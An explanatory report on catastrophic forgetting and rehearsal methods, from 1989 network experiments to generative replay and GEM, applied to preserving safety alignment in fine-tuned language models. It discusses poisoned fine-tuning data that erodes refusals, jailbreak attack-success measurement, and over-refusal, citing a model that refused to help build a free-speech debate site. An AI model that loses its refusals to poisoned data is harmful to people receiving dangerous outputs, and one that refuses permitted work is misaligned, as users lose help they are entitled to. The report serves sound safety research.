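# Rehearsal and generative replay: from continual learning research to language model alignment

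## Forgetting, rehearsal and aligned language models: the basic ideas

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in a neural network's performance on what it learned earlier when it trains on new data. For example, a network that has learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones may start to fail at this soon after it begins to learn twos and threes. Rehearsal, or experience replay, is a simple remedy that mixes some examples from the earlier training into the later training. In generative replay, a generative model (one that produces artificial data resembling its training data) supplies substitutes for old examples that are no longer available. These methods come from continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies training on data that change over time.

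Researchers first demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in small networks in 1989 and 1990, and it now also affects language models. Companies train these models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a process known as alignment. They or their customers then train the models further, for example on mathematics problems or program code. This can make the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes this loss as catastrophic forgetting in alignment.

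### Loss, gradient and training step

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. To train it, one needs a loss: a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired outputs on some set of examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves each weight a small distance in the opposite direction:

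new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training repeats the step many times, usually with a few new examples each time.

This formula uses only the data in the current loss, so if the old examples are absent, nothing in the step protects performance on them. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that the steps that lower the new loss will probably push the weights away from the values that suited the earlier task. The experiments of 1989 and 1990 disproved a 1986 conjecture by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that these many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks.

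Lack of room in the network is a natural suspect, but the evidence points elsewhere. The same network that loses the first task when the tasks come one after the other can learn both when their examples arrive interleaved. Such joint training is the classical upper reference for continual learning methods. It requires keeping all the old data and paying to train on them again, which is why rehearsal settles for a sample. The usual form adds the loss on the replayed examples, with some weight λ, to the loss on the current ones:

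total loss = new loss + λ × old loss on the replayed examples

Freezing a network's weights also prevents forgetting, but the network then can't learn anything new. Less extreme methods of reducing forgetting often impair new learning too, a trade-off that continual learning researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. An average score across tasks can hide this trade-off. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network with 0% accuracy on the first task and 100% on the second, which has the same average as a rigid network with 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

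### A model with two weights

A very small example shows the mechanism in full. Let a model take two inputs, multiply each by a weight and add the results, so that its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task consists of one example, the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 2. The new task also has one example, the input (1, 0) with the correct answer 0. Taking half the squared error as the loss gives

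old loss = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

new loss = ½w₁²

Suppose training on the old task ended at the weights (2, 0), where the old loss is 0 and the new loss is 2.

Plain fine-tuning, or further training on the new data alone, uses only the gradient of the new loss, (w₁, 0). The second entry is always zero, so w₂ never changes. With η = 0.1, the first weight shrinks from 2 to 1.8, then to 1.62, and continues towards zero. Training ends at (0, 0), where the new loss is zero and the old loss has risen to 2.

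Joint training begins with the same step. At (2, 0) the old loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the weights move to (1.8, 0). There the old loss is slightly above zero, and its gradient is (−0.2, −0.2). Adding this to the new gradient of (1.8, 0) gives (1.6, −0.2), so the second step leads to (1.64, 0.02). The second weight keeps rising to make up for the fall in the first, until the weights reach (0, 2), where both losses are zero.

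| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| After plain fine-tuning: (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| After joint training: (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

The two tasks are therefore compatible, and plain fine-tuning missed the shared solution because nothing directed it there. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies the general case of linear models with more weights than any one task needs. Each task then has infinitely many perfect solutions, and gradient descent ends at the one nearest to its starting point. In the example, the new task's solutions form the line w₁ = 0, and the point on it nearest to (2, 0) is (0, 0). How well that point fits the old task depends on how the two tasks' sets of solutions lie relative to each other.

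For two tasks that the model sees once each, the worst-case bound on forgetting that Evron and colleagues derived is highest when the tasks are moderately similar. Tasks interfere little if they are nearly identical or depend on unrelated directions in the weights. The bound peaks when the two lines of solutions cross at 45 degrees, as they do in the example. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports the same pattern for models with ample spare weights, and adds that spare weights alone cannot always prevent forgetting. These theorems are about linear models and carry over to deep networks only under special conditions, so they are more useful for explaining the mechanism of forgetting than for predicting how a language model will behave.

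Going back to the old task reduces forgetting. If training returns from (0, 0) to the old example, it stops at (1, 1), and training on the new example again then brings it to (0, 1), where the old loss is ½. Another round on both examples cuts the old loss to ⅛, and each further round leaves a quarter of the previous loss. Rehearsal gets the same benefit without the swings by mixing old and new examples during training.

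However, joint training has not restored the old model. On the input (0, 1), which appears in neither task, the original weights gave 0 and the jointly trained weights give 2. Training on old examples protects performance on those examples and on other inputs that depend on the weights in the same way. Because a language model can receive an unlimited range of inputs, the choice of old examples matters.

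### When no setting satisfies both tasks

Evron and colleagues assume throughout that one setting of the weights solves every task, but sometimes no such setting exists. For example, a model with a single weight w might have an old-task loss of ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and a new-task loss of ½(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. The two losses add up to w² + 1, so no amount of training can bring their sum below 1.

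Replaying the old task with weight λ leads to

w = (λ − 1) / (λ + 1)

With λ = 0, this is plain fine-tuning, which ends at w = −1 with an old loss of 2. With λ = 1, training ends at w = 0 and both losses are ½. With λ = 3, it ends at w = ½, where the old loss is only ⅛ but the new loss is 1⅛. Rehearsal can only trade one loss against the other here. In the two-weight example, any λ above zero leads to the same endpoint, (0, 2), and its size affects only the path and speed of training. Much of the disagreement over how much old data to replay is about which of these two cases a given pair of tasks resembles, and with real data that is rarely obvious in advance.

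### How a language model acquires its behaviour

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model trains on a huge collection of text, and the loss is low when it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. A pretrained model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

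Those later stages are called post-training, and Lambert distinguishes three methods. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests with good responses, still one token at a time. Preference training works on whole responses. People or other models judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the better kind more likely and the worse kind less likely. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict these judgements and then scores the language model's responses. The third method applies reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly through the first two methods, whose examples and judgements are the alignment data that later rehearsal can draw on.

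*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by training on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, a stage for long documents, supervised fine-tuning (another name for instruction tuning), preference training and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-weight model, the stages up to the end of base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9, including repeated trial runs. A language model is thus trained in sequence from the start, and its alignment comes late and uses comparatively little data. The boundary between base training and alignment is not sharp, since the 100 billion tokens already included some instruction data.

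Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weight matrices fixed and learns a correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. Training so few numbers can still change the model's behaviour a great deal.

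Fine-tuning an aligned model can be described directly as continual learning. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety alignment as the first task and fine-tuning on a customer's data as the second. They consider a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. The company controls the alignment data and the training procedure, while the customer chooses the data for the second task. The aim is to learn the customer's task while keeping the loss on the safety data close to its value before fine-tuning.

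With benign data, such as school mathematics problems, there is no evident reason why the two tasks should conflict, and the two-weight example is a fair picture. Alssum and colleagues point out that if a tenth of the customer's examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers, forgetting is not the only threat, because those examples contradict what the model learned before. A large model could memorise the poisoned answers and still refuse every other harmful request. The conflict is over requests that appear in neither set, where one set favours refusing and the other favours answering.

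### Measuring safety after fine-tuning

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. The name comes from research on deliberate attacks, but it is also used when the prompts are plain requests. Alssum and colleagues, for instance, averaged the rate over three published sets of harmful prompts and used another language model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to judge the answers.

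An ASR depends on how one measures it. Many studies of attacks count a prompt as a success if any one of several attempts works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts raise the rate to about 60%, although no single attempt has become more effective. The ASR also depends on the judge, since judges differ in what they count as harmful and in how often they err. A model may also give unsafe answers without an attack, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) pairs each ASR with the rate of unsafe responses to the unmodified prompts. In a fine-tuning study, the natural counterpart to this baseline is the same model's rate before fine-tuning.

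A model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero on ASR, however carefully it is measured, so researchers also measure over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines this as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. Its examples include "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" and a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process. To get many such prompts, Cui and colleagues had one language model write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones that look similar. They kept the 80,000 that a majority of three other models judged safe.

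How closely the two failures go together is in dispute. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones, which suggests that developers mostly buy safety with over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models and found practically no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The models differed, but so did the counting, and this probably explains part of the gap. The earlier study counted refusals on both sides, so a model quick to refuse scores high twice. The audit asked whether the response to a toxic prompt contained harmful content, and a harmless reply passed whether or not it was a refusal. Four of its models, tested on OR-Bench prompts, show how far the measures can separate:

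| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata has both faults, and Qwen largely avoids both. The right-hand column warrants some caution, because Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judge models agreed well on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance.

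For fine-tuned models, the two figures need to be read together. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, a model refused only 1.3% of harmless prompts after plain fine-tuning on poisoned mathematics data, which would look excellent on its own, but its ASR was 76.7%. Accuracy on the new task is also needed, because a model that has learned nothing from fine-tuning can easily remain safe.

### Coexistence and correction

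Two questions recur in the rest of this report: whether the old and new behaviour can coexist in one model and, if not, which should give way. If they can coexist, forgetting is a failure of the training procedure, and a modest supply of old examples may repair it. If they can't, someone has to choose between them, because replay methods don't determine which behaviour is preferable.

The other question is whether the old behaviour is worth keeping unchanged. This seldom came up in classical experiments, because the correct label for a handwritten seven does not change. But van de Ven and colleagues list correcting errors and biases among the uses of continual learning, and aligned models have errors to correct. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3-8B refused to help set up a website for debate about freedom of speech. A method that faithfully reproduced the model's old outputs would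 preserve that refusal along with the useful ones. Adding more safety examples does not solve the problem either, since *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that too many of them lead a model to reject harmless queries.

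## Rehearsal with stored and invented examples, 1989 to 2020

### A network that forgot its sums

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, whose 1989 experiment made catastrophic forgetting widely known, wanted to find out whether neural networks could model human memory. They taught a small network arithmetic in roughly the order children learn it, first the 17 single-digit additions that contain a 1 and then the 17 that contain a 2.

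*Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network and repeats the experiment. The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each of the two digits being added had 12 input units, and the other four represented the operation. Three neighbouring units were on for each digit, for example units 2 to 4 for a 1 and units 3 to 5 for a 2. An output counted as correct if it was closer to the pattern for the right answer than to the pattern for any other answer.

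The network mastered the ones problems in about 35 passes through the set. McCloskey and Cohen then trained it on the twos alone, and its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass and 30% after two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth. Hetherington and Seidenberg found a similar collapse when they averaged over five runs and removed the sums that appeared in both sets. Their network solved an average of 8.6 of the 16 ones problems after one pass through the twos, and 2.8 after five.

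The way the digits were coded partly explains why performance collapsed so quickly. The problems 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 differ in only two of the 28 input units, and their correct answers differ in only two of the 24 output units, so nearly every weight that contributes to the old answer also contributes to the new one. McCloskey and Cohen blamed the sharing of weights in general, which also lets a network generalise from one example to another.

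People forget too, but more slowly. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then learn a different adjective for each nonsense syllable. The volunteers gradually forgot the first list. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network an equivalent task, with extra inputs to indicate which list it should recall. By the time it had trained on the second list enough for people to forget about half of the first, the network had forgotten almost all of it. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units, other learning rates, extra practice on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem.

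Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested encoder networks, which learned to reproduce each input at the output after passing it through a hidden layer. A good reproduction could therefore indicate recognition. Ratcliff trained the networks on items in sequence, then tested whether they could distinguish those items from new ones. Both large and small networks quickly forgot items they had learned well.

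Ratcliff also found that as the networks learned more, their ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or rose and then fell. A network that becomes very good at copying its inputs may copy unfamiliar items just as well, in which case a good copy is no longer evidence that the item was studied. Preventing forgetting does not by itself solve this problem.

### How much the network had lost

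Hetherington and Seidenberg thought that forgetting looked "catastrophic" largely because of the training schedule. Children who move on to the twos addition problems still see the ones sometimes. To test whether the old sums were really lost, they trained a network on the ones and then the twos, after which it solved only 12.5% of the ones. They then retrained it on the ones together with a new set, the threes. Accuracy on the ones reached 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five.

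These figures are weak evidence that the network had retained the ones, because over the same five passes it did about equally well on the threes, which were new to it. The first 25 passes taken together give better evidence. The network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, and a control network that learned both sets from scratch showed no such difference. The weights had therefore kept some trace of the old sums even when the answers were wrong.

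This result suggests that a small amount of rehearsal can restore much of what was forgotten. However, French reports that later researchers found that forgetting in some cases was deeper and did not allow quick relearning.

Most of the early remedies changed the network rather than the training data. French's own method slightly raised the activity of the busiest hidden units for each item and lowered that of the rest. Each item then relied on fewer units, so new items disturbed old ones less. This worked if there were not too many items, but networks with such sparse activity were worse at generalising and at telling items apart.

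McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that prior training could also prevent catastrophic interference if the network first learned a random sample from a domain with strong regularities. Later items from that domain then resembled what the network already knew. Pretrained language models have this advantage to an extreme degree, but after fine-tuning they still stop refusing some requests they used to refuse.

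### Rehearsal without the old examples

Anthony Robins focused on the training data in *Catastrophic forgetting, rehearsal and pseudorehearsal* (1995). He first repeated some of Ratcliff's experiments, including one with a simple form of rehearsal that trained the network on each new item alongside the most recent old ones. This did little to preserve anything older. Robins got much better results with what he called sweep rehearsal, which uses a new random selection of a few old items on every pass. Each old item comes up rarely, but over many passes the network trains on the whole set.

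Sweep rehearsal still needs the old items. Robins's answer for cases where they are no longer available was pseudo-rehearsal, which works as follows:

1. Train the network on the old items.
2. Before any new learning, feed in a random input, such as a string of zeros and ones, and record the output. The input and the recorded output form a pseudo-item.
3. Repeat this until there are enough pseudo-items to practise on.
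4. Train on the new items mixed with pseudo-items, treating the recorded outputs as the correct answers.

The labels must come from the network as it was before the new training. Answers to meaningless inputs can preserve something useful because a trained network computes an output for every possible input, including those it was not trained on. Robins therefore described learning as fitting a function. Each pseudo-item records one point on the old function, and enough of these points will keep the function roughly the same except where the new items require it to change.

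The two-weight model from the previous section shows when this works. Its weights after the old task were (2, 0), its old example was the input (1, 1) with the answer 2, and its new example was the input (1, 0) with the answer 0. If the random input is (0, 1), the old model outputs 0, and training on this pseudo-item together with the new example leads to the weights (0, 0). Plain fine-tuning ended at the same point, so the pseudo-item made no difference. If the random input is (1, 1), the old model outputs 2, which recreates the old example, and training reaches the shared solution, (0, 2).

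With both pseudo-items, the model has three targets to fit with two weights, and no choice of weights fits all three. Training settles at (⅔, ⅔), where the model outputs 1⅓ instead of 2 on the old example and ⅔ instead of 0 on the new one. The label on (0, 1) does harm here because it preserves a part of the old function that no training example ever required. Larger networks can more easily change the function in one place while keeping it fixed elsewhere, but the same conflict remains.

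Random inputs worked in Robins's experiments largely because the networks and the data were simple. The real items were short patterns of zeros and ones with no particular structure, so a random pattern was about as typical as a real one. The input space was also small. Ten binary inputs allow only 1,024 patterns, and a few hundred pseudo-items cover a good part of them.

Random inputs work poorly for rehearsing images, because almost all of the about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels look like static. A network's outputs for static reveal very little about how it recognises a handwritten seven. Ans and Rousset (1997) got somewhat better samples by starting from a random pattern and repeatedly feeding the network's output back in, until the pattern drifted towards something the network had learned. According to Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning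 with Deep Generative Replay*, no one had yet shown that such methods could cope with large, realistic inputs.

### The argument from the brain

In the same year as Robins's paper, a theory of human memory provided a different justification for replay. People with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, often lose recent memories but keep old ones. In severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more, and it is heaviest for the most recent events.

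McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, propose that the brain uses two learning systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, then reinstates it many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, where connections change only a little each time. Because these reinstatements alternate with other experiences, the neocortex can absorb new material without losing the structure it has extracted from the old. In machine learning terms, the hippocampus supplies the neocortex with interleaved training data.

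Three animal studies support the idea that memories move this way. Animals with hippocampal damage remembered material better when they had learned it longer before the injury, a pattern that simple fading cannot produce.

French also describes an experiment on rats, which may lack some of this protection. Rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8. When the experimenters returned to 40 seconds, the rats adjusted no faster than they had to the 8-second delay. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch quickly between them. French considers it one reasonable interpretation that learning the second delay erased the first, and the experiment doesn't support a much stronger claim.

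The theory explains why replaying experiences might help a learner, but not where an engineer can get those experiences, especially when the original data no longer exist.

### A generator and a solver

Shin and colleagues had a better source of artificial examples than Robins, because by 2017 generative adversarial networks (GANs) could produce recognisable images. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

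Deep generative replay pairs a generator with a solver, which is the network that performs the actual task, such as naming the digit in an image. Shin and colleagues call the pair a scholar, because it can learn a task and also teach it to another network. When a new task arrives, training goes through these steps:

1. The old generator produces images that resemble those of earlier tasks.
2. The old solver labels them.
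3. A new generator trains on a mixture of the new task's images and the generated ones, so that it can later reproduce both.
4. A new solver trains on the same mixture, using the true labels for the new images and the old solver's labels for the generated ones.

The new scholar then replaces the old one, and the real images are no longer needed. The second and fourth steps are pseudo-rehearsal as Robins described it, except that the inputs come from a model of the old data instead of being random.

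For the solver of task i, the loss is

L = r · E[ℓ(Sᵢ(x), y)] + (1 − r) · E[ℓ(Sᵢ(x′), Sᵢ₋₁(x′))]

E is an average, and ℓ measures the gap between an answer and its target. The first average is over real examples x of the new task, with correct answers y as targets. The second is over images x′ from the previous generator, with the previous solver's answers, Sᵢ₋₁(x′), as targets. The mixing ratio r, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new task counts. It corresponds to the weight λ in the previous section, with λ = (1 − r)/r.

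A fixed ratio can leave too little material from the earliest tasks. If r is always ½, the first task supplies half of the material during the second task, a quarter during the third, and a sixteenth during the fifth. Setting r to 1/i for the i-th task gives every task so far an equal share, so r is 0.2 on the fifth task. However, new data then count for less as the sequence grows.

### The digit experiments

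Shin and colleagues first checked whether a scholar could teach a successor that started from scratch, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first solver learned from the real images and scored 98.81% on the test set. Each later solver learned only from the scholar before it, and the next four scored 98.64%, 98.58%, 98.53% and 98.56%. Accuracy therefore fell by 0.25 percentage points over four handovers. The experiment involved no new task, so it measured how well a scholar copies its predecessor but did not test resistance to interference.

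The main experiments added interference between tasks. In one, each task used the same digits with their pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. A solver without replay forgot the earlier tasks, while one with generative replay kept nearly full accuracy on all of them. In another, the solver learned MNIST and then photographs of house numbers, or the reverse. Generative replay preserved performance on the first task as well as replaying the real images did, although a solver without replay did slightly better on the new task.

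The most demanding experiment introduced the digits in pairs, starting with zeros and ones, then twos and threes, until the solver had to tell all ten apart. Shin and colleagues compared four kinds of replay. In the "real images" condition, the old solver labeled the images, just as it did for generated ones.

| Replayed alongside the new digits | Inputs resemble old digits | Labels include old digits | Earlier digits retained |
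|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| Random noise | No | Yes | No |
| Generated images | Yes | Yes | Yes, nearly as well as with real images |
| Real images | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Noise inputs labeled by the old solver failed here, even though the labels still included zeros and ones. This was Robins's method applied to images. The result confirms that the method needed realistic inputs, because the old solver's labels were good enough once it had them.

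A related method, Learning without Forgetting, needs no generator because it uses the new task's inputs. It records how the old network responds to them and trains the new one to keep those responses. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match another's outputs. It depends on the new inputs being similar enough to the old ones for the responses to reflect what the old network learned. When Shin and colleagues trained a network on house numbers and then on MNIST, this method lost accuracy on the house numbers, but much less when it was given generated house numbers.

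### Privacy and the saved generator

Shin and colleagues give privacy as a practical reason to prefer generated examples. A hospital, for example, might be allowed to train on patient scans but not to keep them for later training. With generative replay, it could delete the scans and keep only the scholar.

Generative replay removes the need for an archive of old records, but the generator may still retain information about them. It is trained to imitate its data, and that objective doesn't prevent it from reproducing a rare or distinctive case almost exactly. Replay works best when the generator captures the old data completely, so making the method more accurate tends to make it less private. Shin and colleagues measured accuracy, and the case for privacy rests only on the absence of stored data. A hospital would need to test separately what the generator reveals.

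### Poor samples and errors that build up

Shin and colleagues argue that generative replay is equivalent to joint training if the generator is perfect. They acknowledge that this makes the generator the weak point. Performance suffered when they repeated the paired-digit experiment with photographs of house numbers, which are still fairly simple pictures.

In *Generative Models from the Perspective of Continual Learning* (2019), Timothée Lesort and colleagues trained several kinds of GAN and other image generators on classes that arrived in sequence. They compared plain fine-tuning, rehearsal, generative replay and methods that restrict changes to the weights. Generative replay performed best overall, and the original form of GAN was the best generator. Generative replay gave satisfactory results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), but on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs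 of animals and vehicles) training was unstable and no combination of generator and method solved the problem.

Photographs are harder to generate than handwritten digits because they contain more detail and vary more. A handwritten seven is a few strokes on an empty background, whereas photographs of cats differ in colour, posture, lighting and surroundings. A generator may blur these details or leave out whole groups of cats, so the solver trains on a narrow and distorted version of the old class. The solver may even learn to use the distortion as a clue, since during training every blurred image belongs to an old class and every sharp one to a new class. It would then be likely to assign real photographs of cats, which are sharp, to a new class.

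These faults can also build up. The first generator learns from real cats, but the second learns about cats only from the first generator's pictures, and the third from the second's. By the tenth task, the old images come from the ninth generator, whose cats are the result of eight rounds of copying. If each round loses 5% of the variety among the cats, about 66% (0.95⁸) is left after eight rounds. The procedure cannot restore the rest, because it no longer has the real images to compare against.

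The chain of five scholars on MNIST lost very little in this way because each copy was nearly perfect, so it is a poor guide to what happens with photographs. A stored image doesn't deteriorate however often a network trains on it, and small buffers of real examples later proved hard to beat. Generative replay is better suited to language, because a language model already produces fluent text.

### Replaying internal representations

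In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (2020), Gido van de Ven, Hava Siegelmann and Andreas Tolias looked for a way around the difficulty of generating images. They first found that on easy problems such as MNIST digits, even low-quality samples from a weak generator prevented most of the forgetting, but that ordinary generative replay failed on natural images.

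Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias's main remedy was to train the generator to produce features instead of images. When a network classifies a photograph, its lower layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers that describe features such as edges and textures, and its upper layers use this list to choose a class. During replay, the generated features enter the network halfway up and pass through only the upper layers, alongside the features of real new images. This makes the generator's task easier, because it no longer has to produce convincing images. The researchers point out that the brain probably doesn't replay memories all the way down to the retina either.

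The method depends on the lower layers staying much the same. If they changed, a list of features that once described a cat would no longer describe one, and replaying it would train the upper layers on wrong information. In the main test, on CIFAR-100, the network had to learn 100 classes of photographs, ten at a time. The researchers trained the lower layers on CIFAR-10 beforehand and then froze them. Freezing keeps those layers from forgetting by stopping them from learning, so it works only if the features they already detect are good enough for the new classes.

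Several smaller changes accompanied this one. The generator became part of the classifier, running through feedback connections from the upper layers to the lower ones, so it no longer had to be trained as a separate network. The researchers could generate samples of a particular class, and they switched off a different set of units for each class during generation, which reduced interference between classes inside the generator. The old network also labelled each sample with a probability for every class instead of a single class, so the label for a sample halfway between a cat and a dog reflected the uncertainty.

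With all of these changes, the method performed better on CIFAR-100 than the other methods tested that stored no data. It still fell well short of joint training on the real images.

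## Using stored examples to restrict updates: GEM and A-GEM, 2017 to 2018

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, a method that stores real examples from earlier tasks but trains the network only on the new task. GEM uses the stored examples to check each update, and corrects any update that would make the network worse at an earlier task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato avoided ordinary rehearsal because they expected training on a small buffer to cause overfitting, where the network would memorize the few stored examples and lose the general skill.

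"Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning," the 2017 paper that introduced GEM, raises a different objection to distillation. A network that must reproduce its old outputs can't get better at an old task, even if the new task teaches it something useful. GEM keeps the loss on an old task from rising but lets it fall.

### The condition on each update

GEM keeps a separate memory for each past task. At every step it computes the gradient g of the loss on the new examples and, for each past task k, the gradient gₖ of the loss on that task's memory. A small training step with learning rate η changes the loss on task k by about

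−η ⟨g, gₖ⟩

The brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. A positive inner product means that the step should lower the old loss as well as the new one, and a negative one means that it should raise the old loss. GEM therefore requires

⟨g, gₖ⟩ ≥ 0 for every past task k

In geometric terms, the new gradient may not make an angle of more than 90 degrees with any of the old ones.

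Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used this condition in place of a stricter one, that the loss on each memory never exceed its value at the end of the previous task. They reasoned that if no single step raises an old loss, the steps together can't raise it either, so there is no need to keep a copy of the old network for comparison.

### Finding the nearest permitted update

When g violates the condition for one or more tasks, GEM replaces it with the closest list of numbers g̃ that satisfies all of them:

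minimise ½‖g − g̃‖² subject to ⟨g̃, gₖ⟩ ≥ 0 for every past task k

This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It has one unknown for every weight in the network, about 1.1 million in the largest experiment, and GEM would have to solve it at every step.

Fortunately, the solution always has the form

g̃ = g + v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + … + vₜ₋₁gₜ₋₁

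where t is the number of the current task and none of the v's is negative. It is enough to find the v's, one for each past task, by solving an equivalent problem called the dual:

minimise ½ vᵀGGᵀv + gᵀGᵀv subject to v ≥ 0

The rows of the matrix G are the past gradients, so GGᵀ contains their pairwise inner products. With 20 tasks, the dual has at most 19 unknowns.

The formula for g̃ also shows how close GEM is to rehearsal. Adding v₁g₁ to the new gradient has the same effect as adding the first task's loss to the training objective with weight v₁. Rehearsal uses a replay weight λ chosen in advance, whereas GEM recalculates a weight for every past task at every step. It gives each task just enough weight to stop its loss from rising, and none if the loss wouldn't rise anyway. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found it helpful to add a little extra rehearsal by adding a small constant γ to the v's,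 which they set to 0.5 in all their main experiments.

### Measuring transfer between tasks

Because average accuracy can hide forgetting, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested the network on all T tasks after it finished each one. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j just after training on task i, and b(j) is the accuracy on task j before any training, their three measures are:

- average accuracy: the mean of R(T, j) over all tasks
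- backward transfer: the mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over all tasks except the last
- forward transfer: the mean of R(j − 1, j) − b(j) over all tasks except the first

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on performance on earlier tasks, and a large negative effect is called catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer is the improvement that earlier learning gives on a task the network has not yet seen.

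GEM's results on rotated digits illustrate backward and forward transfer. The network scored 71.5% on the first task immediately after learning it and 73.0% after all 20 tasks, so this task contributed +1.5 percentage points to backward transfer. It scored 64.4% on the second task before training on it, compared with 9.6% for the untrained network, a forward transfer of 54.8 points.

However, backward transfer can hide a loss. Accuracy on that first task rose to 83.9% after the second task, then fell to 73.0% by the end. In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) report a forgetting measure that subtracts the final accuracy from the highest earlier one. For this task, it would give about 11 points of forgetting, while backward transfer shows a small gain.

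### Experiments with digits and photographs

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used three sequences of 20 tasks and let the network see each new example only once. Two sequences used MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images per task. One scrambled the pixels in a different fixed order for each task, and the other rotated the digits by a different angle for each task. The third sequence divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into groups of five, with 2,500 photographs per task. For the photographs, the network had a separate output layer for each task and was told which one to use, so it had to choose among only five classes at a time, which is much easier than choosing among all 100.

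The methods compared with GEM included elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and iCaRL. EWC penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. iCaRL stores examples, uses distillation to preserve the old outputs, and classifies a new image by comparing it with the stored ones. The table gives the final average accuracy and, in brackets, the backward transfer in percentage points.

| Method | Permuted digits | Rotated digits | CIFAR-100 |
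|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.2% (−19.8) | 53.1% (−9.0) | 46.3% (−12.3) |
| A separate small network per task | 45.2% (0) | 62.4% (0) | 42.4% (0) |
| EWC | 61.9% (−16.5) | 54.6% (−20.5) | 49.8% (−8.0) |
| iCaRL | not applicable | not applicable | 54.6% (−8.3) |
| GEM | 82.6% (+2.5) | 86.1% (+0.5) | 67.8% (+0.4) |

GEM had the best accuracy on all three and, on average, no negative backward transfer. Backward transfer can be misleading on its own, as the separate networks show. They forgot nothing, because each trained on only one task, but they were too small and had too little data to learn well.

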